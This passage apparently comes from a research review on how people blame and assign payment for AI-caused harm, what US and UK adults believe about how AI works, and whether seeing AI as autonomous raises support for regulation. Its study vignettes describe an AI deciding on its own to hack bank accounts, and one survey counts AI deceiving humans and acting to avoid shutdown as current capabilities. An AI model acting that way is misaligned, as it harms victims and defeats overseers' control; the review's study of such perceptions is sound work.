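Suppose a delivery van's brakes fail and it rolls into a parked car. The failed brakes caused the damage, the mechanic who skipped the brake check is to blame, and the delivery company pays for the repair. "Who is responsible?" could refer to cause, blame or payment, and the same person may answer differently for each.

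The law can make people pay for harm even when they did nothing wrong. For example, a restaurant owner may have to pay if a cook leaves fish out overnight and a customer gets sick. This is vicarious liability, an employer's duty to pay for an employee's carelessness. Under strict liability, the maker of a faulty product pays even if the victim cannot prove that the maker was careless. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the European Union will apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, while no US jurisdiction has such a rule for AI. One old argument for strict liability is that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. That argument applies whether or not the manufacturer controlled what the product did.

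### A bank hack with and without orders

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, provides the most detailed recent evidence. It reports five experiments with native English speakers in the UK and the US, recruited through Prolific. In the first experiment, 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asked a widely used AI to "generate money quickly." The AI determined on its own that hacking bank accounts was the best way to do this, and the bank and its clients lost millions of dollars.

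Participants scored Henry and the AI from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the losses, deserved blame and could have foreseen what would happen. They scored each separately, so the two scores did not have to add up to 100. The AI averaged 80 for causing the losses and 78 for blame, while Henry averaged 42 for causing them and 45 for blame.

The second experiment varied how much the AI did on its own. About 160 people each read one of three versions:

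- **Low autonomy:** Henry orders the AI to get money by hacking the bank.
- **Medium autonomy:** Henry asks only for money, and the AI chooses to hack the bank.
- **High autonomy:** Henry tells the AI that he hopes to fund a political campaign. The AI has come to value influence, and decides for itself both to get money and to hack the bank.

The first version is a case of misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI to do harm. The other two are cases of misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals or uses methods that people did not want.

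| AI's autonomy | AI: cause | Henry: cause | AI: blame | Henry: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Medium | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| High | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The AI hacked the bank in every version, but it got much less blame when Henry had ordered it to. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an obedient AI as a mechanism that carries out the user's intention. That is plausible, but the low-autonomy version also differs from the medium-autonomy one in calling Henry "malicious" and having him order a crime, which made him the obvious person to blame.

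The comparison between medium and high autonomy is cleaner, because Henry does not ask for a crime in either version. No score differed significantly between the two. Once the AI had chosen the method, it seems to have mattered little whether it had also chosen the goal. Henry still scored 49 for blame in the high-autonomy version, although he had only talked about his plans.

In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. When the AI told Henry to "generate money quickly" and Henry chose to hack the bank, his blame rating was 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same choice. When the AI ordered Henry to hack the bank, his rating was 87 and the AI's was 57. Following orders therefore reduced Henry's blame much less than it had reduced the AI's, possibly because people think a human can refuse.

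### Adding the developer

The fourth experiment comes closest to testing whether people blame the programmer, because it added the AI's developer to the story. In the low-autonomy version, the developer had found during testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the medium-autonomy version, the developer had not done enough security testing, and Henry left the AI running while he went grocery shopping. The table gives the average scores from 81 people who read the first version and 78 who read the second.

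| | Low: cause | Low: blame | Medium: cause | Medium: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry | 86 | 88 | 38 | 36 |
| AI | 54 | 49 | 73 | 68 |
| Developer | 78 | 78 | 82 | 82 |

Henry got the most blame when he had ordered the crime. Otherwise, the developer got the most, even though the AI had chosen by itself to hack the bank. An AI's autonomy therefore doesn't seem to excuse its developer, at least when the developer has been careless.

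But the developer was careless in both versions, so participants may have blamed it for poor safety work rather than for programming the AI. Carro and Lagnado also did not ask whether participants thought an AI could do only what it was programmed to do. Participants could have given the same scores whether or not they held this belief.

Participants thought the developer who had seen the test results could foresee the harm better than the one who had not tested enough (81 versus 62), but they blamed the two about equally. They apparently did not accept ignorance as an excuse when the developer could have found out.

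In the medium version, participants blamed Henry less than in the second experiment (36 against 50), while blame for the AI did not differ significantly. Adding a second human seems to have reduced the blame on Henry but not on the AI. This comparison is weaker than the others because it is between separate experiments, whose stories also differed in other ways. For example, the fourth experiment left out Henry's political campaign.

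The fifth experiment also reduced Henry's blame, without adding another person. It described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had medium autonomy, the average blame rating was 70 for the model, 79 for the tool and only 28 for Henry. If this result holds up, a lawyer could make a user look less guilty by describing the software in more detail.

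### Blaming a robot, an employee or a company

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked 513 people in the US about Jarvis, who spreads a fertilizer that pollutes groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis knew about the pollution in some versions but not in others. Either a dry season left many people ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody was harmed.

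Participants judged the action about equally wrong whoever did it, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered most. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They even blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, but the difference was only just significant when the robot knew and not significant when it didn't.

Stuart and Kneer suspect that when real harm occurs, people look for a human who is "really" responsible. The programming belief could be one reason. However, they asked only about Jarvis, so they could not check whether the blame not placed on the robot went to its makers, its owner or nobody.

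Other studies have also found that responsibility shifts from machines to people. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo et al., 2021) reports from experiments with 5,904 people that delegating work to AI tends to move responsibility up the chain of command. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people held a human more responsible for wrongdoing when the human's teammate was an AI. The paper attributes this to people seeing AI's autonomy as limited. In both cases, the person held responsible may be a manager or colleague who wrote none of the AI's code.

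### Does it matter that the system learned?

Some philosophers argue that systems that learn create a "responsibility gap". If a system's makers could neither predict nor control what it learned, it may seem unfair to blame them, and the system itself cannot deserve punishment. Others reply that the makers are responsible for choosing to release something they did not understand. The programmer of a spam filter never wrote a rule about the word "free", but could have tested the filter on a friend's invitation before relying on it.

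Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, tested whether ordinary people see a gap in responsibility. In the last of three experiments, 538 people read about a hospital AI that gave an emergency patient low priority. Some also read that the AI had learned which patients to prioritize without explicit rules from its developer, while the others read nothing about how it worked. The added information had no significant effect on how much people blamed the AI, the developer or the hospital.

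The sentence also did little to change how much people thought the developer had programmed or controlled the decision, so the experiment cannot show whether believing that a system learned would change whom people blame. Participants may have skimmed the sentence, or they may have thought that a developer who sets up the learning still controls the result. If the second explanation is right, the word "learned" is unlikely to change many students' minds by itself.

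Across the three experiments, Lima and colleagues analyzed 993 participants' written explanations of how much they had blamed the AI. Of these participants, 443 (45%) mentioned that humans had developed the AI or that its programming limited it. On a seven-point scale, they blamed the AI about one point less than others did and the developer about half a point more, after adjusting for the other reasons they gave and the version of the story they read.

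This is the best evidence here that people hold programmers responsible because they believe the AI was programmed. But the 45% includes people who wrote only that humans developed the AI, which is true, so it doesn't measure how many people hold the programming belief. The link is also a correlation, and someone who already wanted to blame the company might have mentioned programming to justify it.

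Another 417 people wrote that the AI itself was to blame or stressed its part in the decision. They blamed the AI more, as expected, but they also blamed the developer slightly more. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) raises the concern that designers and users could hide behind an AI to escape punishment they deserve. In these experiments, however, blaming the AI did not reduce the blame people placed on its developer.

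### Who should pay?

People's wish to punish AI doesn't fit well with their views on compensation. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 3,315 US adults about harm in medicine and war. Participants wanted to punish AI programs and robots to some extent, though less than humans who did the same thing. But they doubted that punishment would deter a machine, and most opposed letting machines own assets. Without assets, a machine can't compensate anyone, so somebody else would have to pay.

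People usually hold the developer responsible. In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?*, Lima, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues (2023) asked 572 people how much users and developers should pay in 37 cases. People expected both to pay, and developers to pay more. *Human Perceptions of AI-Caused Harm* (2025) reports the same pattern, but that chapter seems to draw on the same research, so it probably shouldn't count as separate support.

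Nguyen and colleagues studied how people reassign an AI's share of the fault when the AI cannot be held legally responsible. They asked 199 US adults to act as jurors in two cases each, such as one in which an AI deleted a business's data. The jurors divided the legal fault among the victim, the user, the company running the AI and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without it.

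Three jurors in a case about a leaked manuscript started with the same answer and ended with different ones:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror 1, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror 2, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror 3, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror 1 treated the AI's fault as the company's, as the programming belief would suggest. Juror 2 increased everyone's share proportionally. Juror 3 blamed the company less than before and the victim more. If the victim lost $100,000 and the court reduced the compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the victim would receive $90,000 under Juror 1's answer and $75,000 under Juror 3's.

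In 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, jurors moved some of its fault to the victim or the user. Much of this came from scaling up the remaining parties' shares in proportion, as Juror 2 did. Only 27% gave the victim or the user more than a proportional share. Even so, most jurors who blamed the AI did not pass all of its fault on to the company behind it.

One juror wrote that the AI was at fault for deleting the files but could delete them only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to," and gave the AI 35% of the fault. Someone can apparently believe that a company sets the limits on what an AI does and still blame the AI for what it does within them.

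### What invented cases can show

Participants in these experiments are given facts that people would argue about in real life. Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI had decided "autonomously" to hack the bank. In court, the company might say that the user had hinted at a crime, the user might say that the company had ignored warnings, and experts might disagree about why the AI did it.

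The way researchers ask the question matters too. Carro and Lagnado had participants rate the AI's blame on a separate scale, and its average was never far below 50 when the AI did the hacking. Nguyen and colleagues had jurors divide a fixed amount of legal fault, and in three-quarters of the answers the AI got none. The cases also differed, so the format may not explain the whole gap, but either study alone could mislead a reader about how readily people blame machines.

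Most participants were paid online volunteers who answered alone, with no lawyers, other jurors or injured person present. Studying real verdicts would avoid these problems, but verdicts can't show how much jurors blame an AI, because courts don't list an AI among the parties who can be at fault.

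## How do adults in national surveys think AI works, and how much regulation do they want?

Most US adults are wrong about how chatbots produce their answers, and most want more regulation of AI, so many people must fall into both groups. But pollsters seldom report whether support for more regulation varies with how people think AI works.

### Databases, scripts and rules

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, worked with Tavern Research to survey 2,301 US adults. Two of the questions were about how AI learned to write and what it does when someone asks it something. *How do people think AI works?* reports the results from the survey's public dataset.

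| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How did AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What does AI do when it replies? | It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | It guesses which words should come next | 28% |
| | It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
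| | A human in the background writes the answer | 6% |

When asked how AI learns, 39% of respondents correctly answered that it read huge amounts of text. Only 28% correctly answered that it replies by guessing the next words, so at least 11% were right about how AI learns but not about how it replies. Some of them may think, as one student in a study of AI errors did, that a model goes back to the text it learned from for each answer.

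People who used chatbots regularly did no better on the second question; 27% chose the right answer and 44% chose the database. On the first question, frequent users and college graduates did better than others. Older respondents tended to say that programmers wrote the rules, while the youngest adults were the most likely to answer correctly.

The database answer is the most common mistake, but it doesn't quite match the programming belief, since a company could store answers without writing rules for producing them. The script answer is closer, because somebody has to write a script. The closest answer, which 33% gave, is that programmers wrote down rules for how to write. But someone who gave that answer might still think that programmers supplied the grammar and that AI works out for itself what to say.

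Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to asking about the programming belief directly. In October 2025 they asked 2,519 US adults whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do." Of these, 41.5% agreed, 33.3% disagreed and 25.2% neither agreed nor disagreed. Half of those who agreed chose "somewhat agree", and only 7.4% of the whole sample agreed strongly.

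The word "tell" is ambiguous because it could mean writing code, as a programmer does, or typing a request, as a chatbot user does. Someone who agreed may have meant only that ChatGPT waits for a person to ask it something, which was true of most chatbots most of the time.

However, Eom and colleagues had given respondents some reasons to disagree with the statement. Their survey described AI as technology that lets machines "learn" and change, and said that some AI can therefore work without human supervision. It also said that generative AI learns patterns from existing data. More than four in ten people agreed with the statement after reading these descriptions, and the share might have been higher without them.

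Both results are far above the 3% of Cypriot pupils who mentioned, unprompted, that people develop or program AI. The comparison is loose because those were children in another country, but it fits the suspicion that many people will accept the programming belief when asked about it in a survey, even though few bring it up themselves.

People who agree that generative AI only does what humans tell it can still hold different views about blame and danger. In the same survey, 65% agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. Since 41.5% agreed with the first statement, at least 7% of respondents must have agreed with both. Similarly, 69.5% expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful consequences that nobody intended, so at least 11% must have held this view while agreeing that generative AI only does what humans tell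 it. These two views are consistent because a machine can do exactly what it is told and still cause unintended harm, as in Norbert Wiener's example of the bottle factory.

### Tests of what people know

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a broader test of AI knowledge. In July 2026, 5,154 US adults judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and they got 48% right on average. People who used AI every day got 49% right, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works. Among all adults, 59% said they understood the basics, up from 50% in late 2024.

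Respondents may not have been guessing, even though their average score of 48% is close to chance. In autumn 2024, an earlier round of the same project let people answer "not sure". If the 2026 survey did too, some of the lost marks came from people who said they didn't know. Rutgers published the average but not the score for each statement, so the result doesn't show how many people think that AI only follows its programming.

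In the 2024 round, a high total could also reflect skepticism about AI rather than knowledge of it. According to Schumann, the survey used eight statements, three true and five false, and put the 23% of respondents with five or more correct answers in the "high knowledge" group. A person who marked every statement "inaccurate" would have scored five and been placed in that group.

The correct answers to questions about AI can also change as the technology improves. In the early 2020s, the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, gave 1,547 US adults a true-or-false quiz of 20 questions. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* reports that only 16% got the 12 correct answers needed to pass. The quiz marked 79% wrong for believing that AI can write basic software by itself, but they would be right today. Answers split almost evenly between "true", "false" and "don't know" on whether AI can think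 for itself. The quiz counted "false" as correct. People with the programming belief would also answer "false", so at most about a third of adults held that belief consistently at the time.

Northeastern University (2023) surveyed 1,001 US adults in 2023 and found that 68% said they understood how AI works, based on what they had seen in the media. However, 64% did not know which version of ChatGPT was the latest. People could understand the technology without knowing this, but the result suggests that many had not been following the subject closely. The survey also found that 64% agreed that the government should regulate AI, at a time when fewer than a third of respondents had used a program like ChatGPT.

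### How much regulation people want

The Searchlight survey also found that 67% of people worried more about too little regulation of AI, while 12% worried more about too much. Other pollsters have offered different choices. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which reports a poll of voters, and the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) both come from groups that campaign on AI safety.

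| Choice offered | When | More or stricter | Less or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about too little regulation, or too much (Searchlight) | August 2025 | 67% | 12% |
| Support slow, heavily regulated development, or oppose strong regulation (Future of Life) | Sept.–Oct. 2025 | 73% | 12% |
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | June 2026 | 78% | 14% |
| Government has done too little, or too much (Annenberg) | June–July 2026 | 68% | 8% |
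| Strict regulation because of risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation (Rutgers) | July 2026 | 59% | 25% |

The two campaign groups got the highest figures, but question wording may explain this as well as any other factor. The AI Policy Institute's alternative to standards was no regulation at all, which few people want for any powerful technology. Rutgers offered minimal regulation and gave innovation as the reason for it. That option did much better, though more than twice as many people still chose the stricter one. YouGov (2026), a commercial pollster, found that 48% of US adults wanted AI to be much more regulated and another 27% wanted it somewhat more regulated.

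"More regulation" can mean very different policies. In the Searchlight survey's question about the pace of development, 62% wanted progress to continue with safety testing. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, where respondents rated several approaches separately, 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. Some people would probably accept either policy. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten adults would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or faster access to a medical procedure. Rules about such decisions would restrict employers, banks and hospitals more than programmers.

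Support can also shrink when a policy involves trade-offs. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* describes a survey of 2,036 people by the nonprofit Fathom in early 2026. Support for international cooperation on AI fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to give up some control. Fathom also reports that support for people's top priorities, such as child safety and corporate accountability, held up when it spelled out the trade-offs. None of the questions in the table includes a trade-off, apart from the hint about innovation in the Rutgers question.

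The Annenberg result is the most reliable of these, because the center drew its sample from a randomly recruited panel and interviewed most of the same people twice. Between the winter and the summer of 2026, the share who thought the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be due to chance. In the summer, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans held this view, as did 63% of people who used AI many times a month or almost daily and 71% of those who had not used it in the past month. Familiarity with AI seems to make people only a little less willing to regulate it, if at all.

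None of these surveys reports separately on students, but some report on young adults. In the Annenberg survey, 74% of people aged 18 to 29 thought the government had done too little, but only 213 of them were surveyed, too few to distinguish their answer from the overall 68%. Eom and colleagues found that 57% of those aged 18 to 25 put AI's risk to society in the top two of five categories, compared with 49% of all adults. These findings and the Searchlight result on how AI learned to write suggest that young adults understand AI slightly better than older adults and worry about it at least as much. But the young adults surveyed include people who have never been to college, as well as computer science majors.

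### The overlap between the two halves

In the Searchlight survey, 45% of respondents thought that AI looks up an answer in a database and 21% that it follows a script. Each person could choose only one answer, so 66% held one of these two views. And 67% worried more about too little regulation. These two groups add up to 133% of the respondents, so some people must be in both. The smallest possible overlap is

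66% + 67% − 100% = 33%

At least a third of US adults, within a few points of sampling error, therefore thought that a chatbot looks up its answers or follows a script and also worried about too little regulation. They make up half of everyone who thought a chatbot works in one of these ways. Believing that a chatbot retrieves ready-made answers doesn't stop many people from wanting more regulation.

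It may still make them either less likely or more likely to want it. The table shows three ways the same totals could have arisen.

| | Lookup or script view: share worried about too little regulation | Everyone else: share worried about too little regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible overlap (33% of adults) | 50% | 100% |
| No relationship (44% of adults) | 67% | 67% |
| Largest possible overlap (66% of adults) | 100% | 3% |

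In the first row, people with a lookup or script view are half as likely as everyone else to worry about too little regulation, while in the last row almost no one outside that group worries about it. The truth is probably far from both extremes, but the published totals fit all three rows equally well.

Only 33% of respondents said that programmers wrote down the rules, the answer closest to the programming belief, and 67% worried more about too little regulation. Because these shares add up to exactly 100%, the two groups might not overlap at all, though that would be very surprising.

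Eom and colleagues found that 41.5% of adults thought generative AI can only do what humans tell it. If that share was the same in the summer of 2026, at least 9% of adults would have held this view and also told Annenberg that the government had done too little. This figure is rough because the surveys were about eight months apart and each has a margin of error, but it is likely that some people hold this view and want more regulation. Someone who thinks a company's programmers decide everything a chatbot says has a good reason to want rules for the company, but might instead think that AI needs no special rules because its makers can always correct it.

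### A survey that compares knowledge with caution

Unlike the other surveys, the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) compares people's views on AI development with their knowledge of AI, although it tests knowledge of what AI can do rather than how it works. The firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 US adults when AI would be able to do various things, or whether it already could. These ranged from harmless tasks, such as recommending movies, to deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down. The researchers counted the last two as things AI can already do. They scored the answers out of 16 and divided people into three groups.

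| | High score (12–16) | Moderate (8–11) | Low (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Would never develop expert-level AI, or only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| Same for superhuman AI | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Call the risk of AI becoming impossible to control a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 77% | 66% | 52% |

The gaps between high and low scorers are too large to be due to chance. Low scorers were more willing than the others to let technology companies decide how to develop advanced AI, which goes against the idea that people fear AI because they don't understand it.

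The scores don't establish that people who hold the programming belief are less cautious about AI. They would probably lose a point for saying that AI will never act to avoid being shut down, but that was one question out of 16, and they could still score well on the rest. The score and the caution are also partly the same thing, because anyone who thinks that AI already deceives people has a reason to be careful with it.

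Age and education could explain some of the difference in caution. Nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or older, while more than a third of the low scorers were under 35. Among high scorers, 53% had been to college, compared with 22% of low scorers. The institute also campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and its survey described expert-level AI as "autonomous AI systems that can independently pursue complex goals" before asking respondents what they thought. They were therefore judging an AI that acts by itself, whatever they believed about ChatGPT.

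People who claimed to know a lot about AI were less cautious about it than people who scored well. Among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of daily users and 39% of low scorers. Given how far daily users overestimated themselves in the Rutgers survey, a pollster who asks people how well they understand AI could easily get the relationship between knowledge and caution backwards.

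### Privacy, jobs and other reasons

People can want more regulation for reasons that don't depend on how AI works. In the Annenberg surveys, 69% of adults expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61% expected it to harm children's safety online, and 58% expected it to harm jobs. A company with complete control of its AI can still use it to collect people's data or replace its staff. Opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% between the two surveys, and people can oppose a data center without believing that AI has a will of its own.

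In the Searchlight survey, 32% of respondents were concerned about humans losing control of AI, and 12% about AI wiping out humanity. Since 67% worried about too little regulation, at least 35% of respondents, more than half of that group, did not name loss of control as a concern. Some of them may also dislike the idea of losing control of AI but have been more concerned about something else.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reviews earlier research and finds that support tends to rise when people learn about specific risks, such as surveillance or discrimination. Support also depends on ideology, trust in institutions and personal experience of technology. Rutgers found that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Changes in how people think a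 language model works probably don't explain such a quick reversal. Yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation in 2026, so groups that differ widely in their confidence in AI can still want similar levels of regulation.

### Surveys outside the United States

British adults want regulation about as much as Americans do. NatCen, a social research organization, reports that 72% support laws regulating AI and 58% think an independent regulator should make sure that people use it safely. Adults under 45 leaned toward oversight by companies, while those aged 55 and over preferred the government or an independent regulator. When they had to choose, people preferred an AI whose decisions someone could explain over a more accurate one. People who think programmers wrote an AI's rules would presumably expect its decisions to be easy to explain.

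*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock, 2026) reports a survey of a representative sample of 2,002 adults. 77% were enthusiastic about the benefits of language models and 70% were concerned about the risks, so at least 47% were both. Between 63% and 70% at least somewhat trusted what the models told them on subjects such as health, elections and the law. Many British people may also think a chatbot looks up its answers, which would explain this trust, but they could trust it simply because it has usually been right.

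Verian (2025) found that 75% of 1,427 adults in Great Britain were concerned about AI replacing human judgment in critical decisions. We can't infer from this worry about control how they think AI works. An AI that strictly follows written rules could replace a judge or a doctor, so people with the programming belief have as much reason to be concerned as anyone else.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares support for AI regulation across several countries, including Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States. It examines knowledge of AI together with perceived risk, trust in technology firms and trust in government, which is better than examining each separately. But a scale from low to high knowledge cannot distinguish people who think AI follows rules from people who think it has a mind, because both would score low.

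### The missing cross-tabulations

A cross-tabulation is a table that groups people by their answer to one question and shows how each group answered another. The simplest one for the programming belief would show the share of Searchlight respondents who worried about too little regulation, among those who said that programmers wrote the rules and among those who said that AI read huge amounts of text. The dataset is public, so anyone with a spreadsheet could make this table without a new survey.

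If all 2,301 people answered both questions, about 760 chose the programmers. Comparing them with everyone else would reliably detect a gap in support if it were roughly seven percentage points or larger. Finding no difference would suggest that teachers can correct the programming belief without changing students' political views.

The analysis should also compare people of similar age, education and party. Older respondents chose the programmers more often, so if they also wanted more regulation, the belief would go with support for regulation even if it had no effect on anyone's opinion. Pollsters planning new surveys could add the statement that Eom and colleagues used, preferably changing "tell them to do" to "programmed them to do", next to a question about a specific rule such as testing before release. Even a careful comparison would show only which opinions go together, and it would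 take an experiment to find out whether one causes the other.

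## Does seeing AI as autonomous make people support stricter rules?

Reading about an AI that acts on its own makes people slightly more worried about AI, but whether it makes them want stricter rules is unclear. The largest set of experiments measured support only for bans, so it would have missed any increase in support for milder rules, such as safety tests before release.

### Why learning how AI works might raise support

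Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, a post on an online AI safety forum, argued that the programming belief makes people feel safe because they assume that someone built each of ChatGPT's abilities into it, understands how that ability works, and knows why nothing can go catastrophically wrong. People ride in elevators calmly for a similar reason: they assume that an engineer has worked out how much weight the cable can hold. If they learned that nobody had, they would be alarmed, even though the elevator itself hadn't changed.

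Ruthenis expected people to become much more concerned if they learned that developers train models without knowing how the finished models work inside. Campaigners could then turn this concern into support for regulation. Ruthenis suggested the slogan "Powerful AIs Are Black Boxes".

Ruthenis admitted to having no hard data and relied on phrases such as "it's been programmed to" in online discussions, and on conversations with people who had little interest in technology. Later surveys partly support the claim about what people believe, since a third of US adults said in 2025 that AI learned to write from rules written by programmers. But the surveys don't show that this belief makes anyone feel safe.

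The argument also combines two beliefs, that someone wrote the system and that someone understands it. A student could learn that models are trained and still assume that engineers understand the result, the way they understand a very small spam filter. A lesson on training might therefore correct the first belief and still leave the student reassured.

### Drugs, weather and magic boxes

Several commenters on the post doubted that most users think of software as something a person wrote. One had a relative who edits customers' photographs, and some of those customers don't know what a file is, although they have emailed files to the business. To such people, the commenter wrote, a computer is a "magic black box". They would probably not be shocked to hear that AI is mysterious too. A software developer added that companies change their programs so often that users don't experience software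 as predictable.

Ruthenis replied that people can make this mistake without a detailed idea of software. They know AI is software and that people write software, so they assume people wrote the AI. Each explanation could be right about different people.

Other commenters pointed out that people are comfortable with many things nobody can fully explain. Breeders produce new varieties of plants, and companies sell drugs, without always knowing what causes their effects. Another commenter mentioned the weather, the immune system and other people's brains, and argued that people can control something even if they can't explain every part of it. Engineers can't redirect a rocket's exhaust once it is burning, but they can design the rocket to send it where they want. Developers can likewise influence a model through its training data.

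Ruthenis answered that people usually have several reasons for feeling comfortable with a technology, and that one of the main ones for AI is that they think of it as ordinary software. Telling them it is as chaotic as the weather or as moody as a person would hardly reassure them. Another commenter noted that a drug endangers only those who take it, while the danger from an AI smarter than people might be much harder to contain.

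The comparison with drugs may support Ruthenis's argument more than the commenters intended. People accept drugs that nobody fully understands partly because regulators make companies test them first. Someone who starts to think of AI as more like a drug than a calculator might therefore want compulsory testing, but not a ban.

Some evidence suggests that people assume protections exist when none are mentioned. Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers to imagine that, ten years from now, they work at a technology company and believe its largest AI model has subjective experience. In the control group, 54% of 178 researchers supported the project and 20% opposed it. In a group of 179 whose version had no safeguards, only 22% supported it and 56% opposed it. If the control group had assumed there were no safeguards, the two groups should have answered alike. These were experts judging an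 unusual project, so the result may not apply to students thinking about ChatGPT. But it does show that support can fall sharply when people can no longer assume there are safeguards, even if they may not have realized they were assuming it.

### An imaginary assistant called Corion

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiments on autonomy. The paper defines autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel. Stories about AI often give a machine both, and the experiments were designed to separate their effects.

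Three pilot studies, with 374 US adults in total, preceded the main experiments. In one, 124 people explained in their own words what autonomy and sentience mean. They associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking and awareness. In another, 100 people ranked the capacities that belong to each. Free will came up for both, which suggests that people don't fully separate the two ideas. The remaining study tested the descriptions for the main experiments on 150 people.

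In the four main experiments, 2,702 US adults read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarizes information. Each description consisted of seven statements and a short story about a cool breeze:

- **Autonomous:** Corion turns itself on when the breeze cools the room, gives up its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat instead.
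- **Not autonomous:** Corion is off when the breeze comes, and stays off until someone turns it on for a new calculation.
- **Sentient:** Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze and is content for a long time afterward.
- **Not sentient:** Corion feels nothing.

Everyone then read about Corion's day at work. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped. Participants rated how much of a mind Corion had. They also answered questions about AI in general, including whether it may harm people, whether it deserves moral consideration and whether they would support bans on some advanced kinds of AI.

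The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both, so some people read about a Corion that could act by itself but feel nothing, and others about one that could feel but not act by itself. The fourth was about twice the size of the third and left out the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", in case they reminded people of ideas they already had.

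The table shows how each description changed the answers, in effect sizes (Cohen's d). Those for experiments 3 and 4 were calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | People | Autonomy: expected harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: expected harm | Sentience: support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | up (0.28) | no significant change | – | – |
| 2 | 256 | – | – | up (0.32) | up (0.30) |
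| 3 | 741 | up (0.24) | no significant change | no significant change | down (0.15) |
| 4 | 1,451 | up (0.11) | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |

In the first experiment, participants rated the autonomous Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 on average, and the other Corion's at 12. Those who read about the autonomous Corion expected more harm from AI, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Their support for bans was about a quarter of a point higher, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance in a group of 254. In the third and fourth experiments, autonomy again raised expected harm without significantly changing support for bans.

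Describing Corion as sentient raised support for bans in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and made no difference in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the third result may differ from the second because ChatGPT came out between the two experiments. Another possibility is that people who read only about Corion's feelings assumed that it could also act by itself. In the second experiment, participants rated the sentient Corion as far more autonomous than the non-sentient one (d = 1.64), although the description covered only sensing and feeling. In the later experiments, participants also read whether Corion was autonomous, so they had less reason to guess.

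### Could the experiments have missed an effect?

In the four experiments, people who expected more harm from AI were also more likely to support bans, with fairly strong correlations of between 0.45 and 0.58. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found the same connection in a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults, where people who saw more risk in AI were more willing to slow its development and ban some advanced kinds. It may therefore seem odd that autonomy raised expected harm but not support for bans.

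One explanation is that the effect on expected harm was too small to have a visible effect on anything else. In the fourth experiment, autonomy raised expected harm by about 0.11 standard deviations. The correlation of 0.58 means that someone who is one standard deviation above average in expecting harm is, on average, 0.58 standard deviations above average in support for bans. If expecting harm is what causes people to support bans, autonomy should have raised that support by about

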